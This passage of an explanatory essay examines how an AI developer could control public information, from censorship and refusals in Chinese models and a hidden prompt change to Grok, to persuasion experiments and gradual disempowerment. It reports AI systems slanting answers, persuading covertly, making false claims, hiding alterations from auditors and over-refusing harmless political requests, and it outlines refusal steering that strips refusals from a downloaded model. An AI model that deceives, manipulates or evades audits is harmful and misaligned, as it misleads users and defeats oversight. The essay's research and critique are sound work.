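To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on government-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 articles changed its description of China from an autocracy to a democracy. Other Chinese news on similar topics had a weaker effect.

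Commercial models show a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with both answers translated into one language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably commercial models tended to describe its government in the local language. This doesn't prove that state media caused the slant, because the companies keep their training data secret, but the Llama experiment shows that state media could cause it.

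It takes less text to influence an AI model in a small language. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The pro-Russian Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into AI training data than to reach human readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this campaign and how the developers of one language model filtered Russian web text by topic to keep propaganda out. A developer could use the same kind of filter to remove accurate reports about itself.

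Outsiders can sometimes detect what a developer included in a model's training data. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. But this test can't show what a developer left out, because a model may fail to complete a phrase that appeared many times in its training data.

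### Later training and refusals

After the model has learned from its initial data, the developer trains it further to shape how it answers and which requests it refuses. During this training, the developer could teach the model to describe every labour dispute at the company as a minor misunderstanding.

The best evidence of AI models refusing political requests comes from China, where the law requires it. Rules that took effect in August 2023 ban AI output that, among other things, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion.

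In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many questions were about events censored on social media or people whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the five American models.

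Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship by stating that the government manages the internet lawfully, without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

Chinese and American models differed much less on less sensitive topics, so worse technology can't fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the 2023 rules, also refused least often. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

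Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. One of them, Kimi, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the city was Chinese and recommended official channels. American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy, so part of the gap may have causes other than Chinese law.

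Users can easily notice when a chatbot refuses a request, but researchers find refusals hard to count because only the person who asked sees them. By contrast, anyone who saved a social media post can later check whether a censor has deleted it. Tests in one language can also miss how a model responds in another. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Google's Bard also responded differently across languages, declining questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answering them in English, as Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*.

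Auditors can look for signs of suppression other than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". Other times the model's visible reasoning included sensitive material that was missing from its answer. Auditors can't make that comparison if the developer hides the reasoning, as OpenAI does to prevent copying.

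A model may refuse a request for reasons other than censorship. To help separate these, *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models help with propaganda, compares how they treat harmless claims and claims critical of China that appear in mainstream reporting. Ten of 19 models treated the two kinds almost alike. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of the critical claims and only 70% of the harmless ones, which suggests that its refusals reflect general caution about politics. Even when researchers find a clear slant, they may not be able to tell where it came from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that the answers varied with the developer's region and the language of the question. But region affects the training data, the choice of languages and the moderation rules, so any of these could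 explain the regional differences.

### Hidden instructions

Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it. Before each conversation, the model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. The developer could add a line telling the model to blame outside agitators for the walkout, and every user would get that explanation within minutes.

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized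 modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) reported that in July, after xAI had started publishing the prompts, the company reversed further changes because Grok was giving racist answers.

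The May incident suggests that one person with the right access can change what a chatbot tells all its users without persuading any editors or reporters. But the change was very clumsy, since the false claims had no connection to what people had asked. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that users detected it themselves. An instruction that changed only the emphasis of answers, and only for questions about the developer's own workers, could have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompt helps only if the company really uses that prompt, which outsiders cannot check.

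### Retrieval and ranking

Since the walkout happened after the model's training ended, the model has to search for news about it. The developer decides which websites the search covers, which pages reach the model and which ones the answer cites. It can leave out the workers' statement and still have the model summarize the remaining pages accurately. The February change to Grok had a similar effect.

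Researchers can look for missing pages by running the same search on another search engine, provided somebody else runs a good one and the pages are still online. It also helps to know where to look. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers without access to a chatbot's code, data or instructions can only question it and make spot checks. If a developer altered one answer in every thousand, auditors who asked 500 random questions would have a 39% chance of getting at least one altered answer, and they would still have to recognise it. The developer could make detection less likely by giving unaltered answers to any account that looked like an auditor's.

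### Logging

The developer can also record who asked about the walkout. Recording doesn't change the answers, so outsiders can't detect it by comparing them. They can see that a question leaves someone's phone, but they need an inspection, a court order or a leak to find out how long the company keeps it and who reads it.

People who know that someone may be watching can become more careful about what they look up. Jonathon Penney (2016) studied traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Traffic had been rising before the leaks, but then it dropped suddenly and kept falling.

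Chatbot logs can be more revealing than a list of Wikipedia pages because people explain their situation when they ask for advice. In the Pew survey, 20% of Americans said they used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. A developer could use these logs to find the people most likely to organise a second walkout, and perhaps to blackmail them.

### What censorship needs to achieve

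Research on China suggests that censors can be effective without hiding everything. Margaret Roberts's 2018 book *Censored* describes three ways censorship works. Fear of punishment keeps people from publishing or reading something. Friction means information takes more time, money or effort to find, so most people give up. Flooding buries it under other material. Fear only works if people know about the threat, but friction and flooding can work on people who don't realise they are being censored. Logging users' questions to an AI can create fear, evasive answers from the AI add friction, and mass-produced articles like those of the Pravda network flood both readers and training data.

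Censors can also be selective. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors left up many posts that harshly criticised the government and its leaders. They mostly removed posts connected to events that could bring crowds onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government.

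Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models also focus on collective action, but less selectively. The models refused 54% of requests for help mobilising people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests to express support without organising anyone. They also refused 42% of requests to express opposition without organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify such criticism instead of helping with it, three of the four correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Their developers may have preferred excessive refusals to the risk of a penalty.

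Refusing harmless criticism deprives a government of information about which policies and officials are making people angry. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a model would be a less informative filter than the older system. But a developer that logged the refused questions could recover much of this information, and would also know who had asked them.

A first developer could let people complain about it freely and still prevent them from acting together. It would have more reason to hide news of a walkout than an essay calling its chief executive a tyrant, because workers elsewhere who heard about the walkout would learn that others are willing to take the risk.

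Friction works partly because many people don't look for what they are missing. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang describe an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some students free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. Another group got free access plus temporary encouragement, including paid quizzes whose answers were in foreign news. They started reading foreign news and continued after the payments ended. They learned about events that China censors, became more pessimistic about its economy and trusted its government less. But they told their roommates only a little of what they had learned.

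A developer that wants to dominate information may therefore not have to block other sources if most people never open them. But the experiment also shows that a temporary reason to look at those sources can change people's reading habits for much longer. A scandal, a war or a sudden price rise might provide that reason. The students had also grown up with censorship, and people used to a free press might notice sooner that something was missing.

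### What AI changes

Until recently, governments could collect far more messages than their staff could read. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers in a country of about 16 million people. If each East German spoke and wrote 16,000 words a day, an employee reading 250 words a minute would have needed about an hour to read one person's words from a single day. Reading everyone's would have taken more than two million full-time readers.

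At 16,000 words a day, a person produces about 21,000 tokens. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, an AI could read everything one person says and writes for about 78 cents a year, or do the same for the whole country for $12 million. This leaves out the cost of collecting the words, which would be much higher for speech than for messages. But many people already carry a device with a microphone and type most of their messages on it, and companies can update these devices remotely.

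AI can also classify posts by meaning. The classification test by Liu and colleagues suggests that today's models could already separate most complaints from attempts to organise, the distinction that Chinese censors seem to care about most. They would still make many mistakes at scale. If people posted 100 million harmless complaints a day and a model misclassified 5%, it would wrongly flag five million. A cautious developer could have a stronger model recheck those, which would still be much cheaper than paying people to do it.

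Older forms of censorship also needed many willing helpers. King, Pan and Roberts reported that a single Chinese website could employ up to 1,000 censors. Each censor has to learn what the government wants hidden and can leak the instructions. Chinese censors and editors have often done so, which is one reason outsiders know so much about the system. An AI developer could give the same instructions to one model, though a few employees would still have to write and install them unless AI did that too.

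An AI could even write a different answer for each reader. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so critics can point to a false sentence in it. Two people who ask a chatbot about the walkout may get different answers, and neither would find this suspicious.

### Why dominance is easier than monopoly

These methods only affect information that passes through the developer's systems. Paper archives, old newspapers and offline hard drives stay as they are until someone physically collects them. Digital archives are more vulnerable. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect that AI agents may one day act as archivists, reorganising collections and affecting which parts people can still find. A developer that ran these agents could hide a document almost completely without deleting it.

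Foreign journalists can report on the walkout as long as the developer doesn't control their country too. To keep their reports out, the developer would need a government willing to block foreign websites, jam broadcasts and search travellers' devices. Even then, the workers can tell their families in person why they walked out. To stop that, the developer would have to listen in people's homes and punish them for what they said.

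People can also run a downloaded model that never contacts the developer. *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows that users can remove political refusals from a downloaded Chinese model. This doesn't remove any slant the model picked up from its training data, and the model won't have information about the walkout unless someone gives it a report. But a user could then have it compare that report with the developer's version without the developer finding out who had asked.

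A developer can dominate public information while ignoring most of these sources. It needs a product that people find more convenient than the alternatives, and most people won't check what the product tells them. If 95% of people hear only the developer's version of the walkout, the other 5% may not be able to do much about it.

To get a monopoly, the developer would have to reach the remaining 5%, and each source it removed would probably be harder to find than the last. It would have to search houses for hard drives and threaten people for what they told their neighbours. Most people would notice this, including many who had never thought of looking for another source. Chen and Yang had to pay students to take an interest in foreign news, but people might become curious about old newspapers without being paid if the developer sent police to confiscate them.

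## Changing what people believe

A developer that could persuade people not to believe old newspapers wouldn't need to confiscate them. News of the walkout could spread freely, but the developer's AI would persuade people who asked about it that the workers had exaggerated. If this kept working on nearly everyone, independent sources could survive without having much effect on what people believed.

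Today's AI can change people's minds better than human experts can, at least in text conversations. But most of the change disappears within months, and people rarely have such conversations unless somebody arranges them.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

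The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
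| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the humans a good chance of beating the AI. The tournament started with 1,154 people, and only the best 87 faced the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

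For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Compared with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards. But they improved by only about one point themselves, which could be chance.

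The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. It then tied with the coached debaters.

In the third experiment, the AI competed against 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

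These are averages, and even straight after the conversation, the AI had failed to persuade about half of the participants who initially opposed a proposal. Of these initial opponents, 48% supported the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of humans.

AI also does better than campaign advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested arguments for letting immigrants who are in the United States illegally pay state residents' lower college fees. A conversation with an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted no more than a minute, so part of the difference may come from the extra time people spent with the AI.

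### Why AI is so persuasive

The AI's main advantage over the debaters seems to be how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and started to appear in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Slowing it down reduced that to about 12, and participants then felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments.

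Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had pointed to the same mechanism. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people who talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to people's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked worse than using no particular strategy. Giving the model personal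 information about the user increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points.

More information doesn't help every model, though. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions and found no overall benefit. For GPT-4.1, the effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

In the 2025 study, the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

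The models' false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants had almost no ability to tell when their partner was making things up.

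A developer could take advantage of this in two ways. When the facts support its position, its AI could overwhelm people with carefully selected true claims, and fact-checkers would find nothing to correct. When they don't, the AI could include false claims, and most listeners wouldn't notice.

### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again. Of those from the first three experiments, 2,782 gave new ratings, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and after four and a half months neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect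 on how much they gave.

The 2025 study found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would be left after five months, but the later follow-up found about 14% after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

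Some effects may be more durable. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that talking to an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect was just as large two weeks later. But two weeks is a short time, and this willingness is a general habit of mind, not an opinion about a particular issue.

It matters less that persuasion fades if the AI can keep repeating its case. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 13 points and 40% of any effect survives to the next month. With one conversation a month, the total effect would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. The developer wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people kept talking to the AI.

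This assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which no experiment has shown. People might get bored or notice the pattern, or they might come to trust the AI more. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from four rounds of conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults, which could help test this assumption.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opportunity to persuade.

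Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, and in no more than a sentence or two. Other participants kept the normal chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

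Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On the five-point scale that participants used, these are shifts of about 0.05 and 0.49 points. Covert persuasion changed the percentage of people who would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21.

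So the open conversation looks about ten times as effective in one unit and 21 times in the other. The standard deviations come from the average of three questions, and any movement along the scale counts. The percentages come from only one of those questions, which the researchers converted into a yes-or-no vote by counting neutral answers as "no". Someone who moved from strong to mild opposition would affect the first measure but not the second.

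The estimate of 1 percentage point is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so dividing 21 by it gives an unreliable ratio. Ten times is the better summary, but even the 0.034 is only just distinguishable from zero.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all participants suggested questions about money and a daily economic news story, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even then, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

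But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even among people the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in these conversations, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because people in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while others might have read the chatbot's remark weeks earlier. The effect of being in the covert group was about three times as large for people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey as for the whole group.

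A similar hidden instruction worked better when people had a reason to discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. When the chatbot had instructions to be positive about social media, participants' views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The researchers had also planned a second survey on basic income to measure how long the effect on that topic lasted, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

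The covert group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they hadn't used it less during the experiment. This reaction would also do little to stop a first developer whose users had no good alternative.

A real developer could go further than these researchers by retraining the model, choosing its sources and slanting its answers on hundreds of subjects instead of one. But the researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about work and money. Most political subjects come up less often. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic data that Velez and colleagues cite.

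A shift of one percentage point, if real, could still decide a close election. A developer might keep friendly politicians in office this way without controlling what most people believe.

### From one conversation to lasting control

Several features of these experiments make it hard to know whether persuasion could keep opinion in place for years.

Most of the conversations were in text, where an AI can deliver much more information than a person. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, and an AI that talked much faster would be hard to follow. Its advantage might therefore disappear in spoken conversation, as it did when the researchers slowed it down. But it would still match some of the world's best debaters, and the developer could let everyone talk to it at any hour.

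The participants had also agreed to take part. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 3,600 people in the United States and Britain judged descriptions of political campaigns. They found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it openly aimed to persuade them or when an AI carried it out. However, using an AI didn't clearly make people less willing to take part. A developer could also avoid the subject of campaigning, since people already come to its AI with questions.

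The developer probably couldn't rely on tiny nudges. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) find little empirical support for the popular idea that seemingly trivial influences easily sway voters. It would need people to hear its arguments, or at least to get much of their information from it.

Participants heard from only one side in each conversation. In real life, someone might talk to the developer's AI in the morning and to a friend who joined the walkout in the evening. Judging by the follow-up figures, the AI would beat a human opponent by 5.6 points at first and 1.5 points some months later if one effect simply subtracted from the other. But the human persuaders in the experiments were strangers. A friend might do much better, and so might an opponent with an equally capable AI.

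The experiments mostly concerned policies, and people can disagree about policies without being wrong about the facts. A developer would also need to change beliefs about what had happened. AI can do this to some extent. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. AI has also persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. If the developer were hiding something, its AI could try to talk people out of a correct suspicion.

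Few people can personally check a conspiracy theory, though. It would be much harder to convince the workers that they had never walked out, or shoppers that prices hadn't risen. Persuasion should work best on distant events, technical questions and other people's motives, where people have to trust someone else's account.

Maintaining people's opinions may also be easier than changing them, because people who already believe the developer only need a reason to dismiss its critics. But the AI would have to provide a convincing reason every time new evidence appeared, and nobody has tested whether it could keep doing that for years.

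### What superhuman persuasion could add

Superhuman persuasion means being much better at changing minds than any human. By a narrow standard, AI has already achieved this in text, since none of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. The worry is that a superintelligence might persuade almost anyone of almost anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests. The comparison makes the danger easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that such an ability is possible, and even adults sometimes fail to persuade children.

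A superintelligence couldn't persuade people much more just by making more claims. Six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute, which is already half the length of a typical conversation in the experiments. If the AI wrote twice as much, people would have no time left to think or reply.

Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains have been modest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much compute adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling the 10.6-point effect they give for the leading models of the time would take nearly five million times as much compute. They also mention theories that human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion.

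This extrapolation could badly underestimate a superintelligence. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. A superintelligence might invent better training methods or find ways of arguing that no human has tried.

A superintelligent AI could also know far more about each person. In the 2025 study, the small benefit from personal information came from people's stated views and a few facts such as their age, education and political party. An AI that had talked to someone every day for ten years would know which arguments had changed that person's mind before, whom they trusted and what they were afraid of. No experiment has tested persuasion based on that much knowledge.

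Manipulation could also become easier over time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an AI could build up a person's trust before it began to manipulate them, and then nudge them when they were already hesitating between two choices. Someone who had received good advice for years would have little reason to suspect one biased answer, and an auditor who saw only that answer might find nothing wrong with it.

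The developer might need to persuade only a few people, such as a president, a judge or the head of a rival company. It would then not have to get millions of people to discuss politics. This approach would work best where a few people held most of the power. It would also be risky, because anyone the AI failed to convince might tell others what it had tried to do.

Persuading the whole public would become easier if most people relied on the same AI. *Artificial Influence*, an early paper on AI persuasion, warns that human beliefs could become highly correlated with those of machines if machines held most of society's persuasive power. Human persuaders disagree with one another, so their influence partly cancels out, whereas copies of one AI could all argue for the same view. People who discussed it afterwards would find that they agreed, which might make them more confident.

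Even a superhuman persuader needs people to listen. Someone who had caught the AI lying could stop talking to it and warn their friends to do the same. The people who most distrusted the developer would be the hardest for its AI to reach, unless they had nobody else to ask.

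## Displacing human writers, experts and institutions

The developer's AI could become people's only source of information even if the developer never silenced or deceived anyone. If the AI explained the news better than newspapers, answered questions better than encyclopedias and taught better than most teachers, all at a lower price, people would choose it freely. The human sources would then lose the money and staff they need to continue.

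### From lost readers to lost skills

A local newspaper near the data centre where the workers walked out might earn $1 million a year from subscribers and spend $900,000, mostly on reporters. If a fifth of its subscribers cancelled and asked the developer's AI instead, revenue would fall to $800,000, but reporting a story would cost as much as before. The paper would lay off reporters and cover less, which would give the remaining subscribers a reason to leave. If it closed, the next walkout might go unreported.

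The Reuters Institute found that only about one person in ten so far gets news from a chatbot each week. But more than half of these people don't regularly click through to the original articles, so a chatbot can use a newspaper's reporting in an answer without sending the newspaper a visitor.

Marchal and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. Using AI may help newspapers survive by cutting their costs, but a newspaper that writes with the developer's AI is a less independent check on the developer.

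The AI would still need people to find out about new events. If too many newspapers closed, its answers about local events would get worse, and the developer might have to hire reporters or buy recordings from witnesses. The public would still get news, but the developer would decide which events to pay to have covered.

Skills could disappear before the jobs do. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, and employers have less reason to train them. Marchal and colleagues also worry that an AI that solves problems before users have noticed them gives users less practice at asking questions and judging answers. Fewer people would then be able to tell when the AI was wrong.

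### Mathematicians and the cost of checking

Mathematics shows how quickly a profession can take up AI. Between April and August 2026, the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% to 25%, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

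Some of this increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose what they were already doing. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers all 152 new papers in two fields from one week in September. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself in 34.9% of the papers, and only for things like language or figures in another 5.3%. They said they had used no AI in 3.9%, and the remaining 55.9% had no statement. De Bie thinks the disclosures probably understate actual use.

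In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals to require detailed statements disclosing AI use. The essay is part of a series about how AI now makes papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. If a referee needs two days to check each result, eight hours of AI output would take one referee 16 working days to check.

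Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step. This establishes that the proof is correct, though not that anyone understands it or that the theorem is interesting. Reporters have no such program to check what happened at an event like a picket line.

Etingof and Gerovitch don't expect AI to make mathematicians obsolete. They think mathematicians will care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and explanation. Mathematicians could use AI to repair errors in older papers, and universities could judge candidates by talks and oral examinations instead of publications. There would then still be people who could question the AI, but somebody would have to keep paying them after AI had taken over most of the proving.

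### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. This gives a reason to doubt that people would notice losing the influence they have just by being needed. They vote and boycott deliberately, but they rarely notice this other influence because no modern society has ever been without it. The closest examples are governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so can give them less attention.

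The same reasoning applies to sources of information. A newspaper that bores or misleads its subscribers may lose the income it depends on, but a developer that earned most of its money from AI that ran factories and designed medicines could lose all its chatbot subscribers without much financial harm.

Culture could also become less dependent on people. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI can create ideas, pass them on and select which ones spread. Human writing might still flourish, but they compare its possible future to the present position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

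Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a healthy institution rescues a failing one, this often just moves the problem. For example, if a government subsidised newspapers that had lost their readers, the newspapers would depend on the government, which might itself depend on taxes from the developer.

### Would people let it happen?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people would still own companies and wealth after AI had taken their jobs. AI might supply most culture, but people would pay for it and could refuse what they disliked. People whose AI exploited them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

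This works best for harms that people can see. They may see someone who wastes ten hours a day on an addictive chatbot as a bad example, but they can't tell by looking that someone has a false belief about a distant walkout. Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture shapes what people want, so people's choices as customers are not an entirely independent check on culture.

According to the notes, if alignment were solved, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading and agree to change course. A future in which every human loses power is therefore, by the notes' estimate, about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But everyone else could still lose power, and the first developer's executives, who would be among those who kept it, could come to dominate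 public information without having planned to.

A slow decline would at least give people time to respond, perhaps with the help of AI. That depends on the speed of takeoff and on whether enough people still want to know. To make the best case for the opposing view, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which most people choose AI that plays down the long-term danger and ignore rigorous studies showing that their AI is unreliable, partly because the AI does well on questions whose answers are easy to check.

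*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such scenarios treat the public as too passive. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would reduce it, such as organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The effects of the machine-breaking were mostly short-lived, but Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. Journalists and teachers also know how to reach an audience.

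Countries would probably respond differently. Jedlička expects labour protections and stricter AI laws to soften the shock in the European Union, and the Communist Party to keep a tighter hold on AI in China. A developer might therefore displace most American newspapers and still have to deal with French ones. Jedlička does not estimate how strong this resistance would be, but it makes a decline that varies by country more likely than a worldwide one.

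### When AI learns from its own users

A developer's AI learns from what people write, people learn from the AI, and some of what they write next goes into training its successors. Suppose an early model calls the walkout a minor misunderstanding. Users repeat this online, and the claim then appears in the next model's training data in what look like many independent human sources.

Something similar has already happened by accident. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in later training data. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies now readily act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

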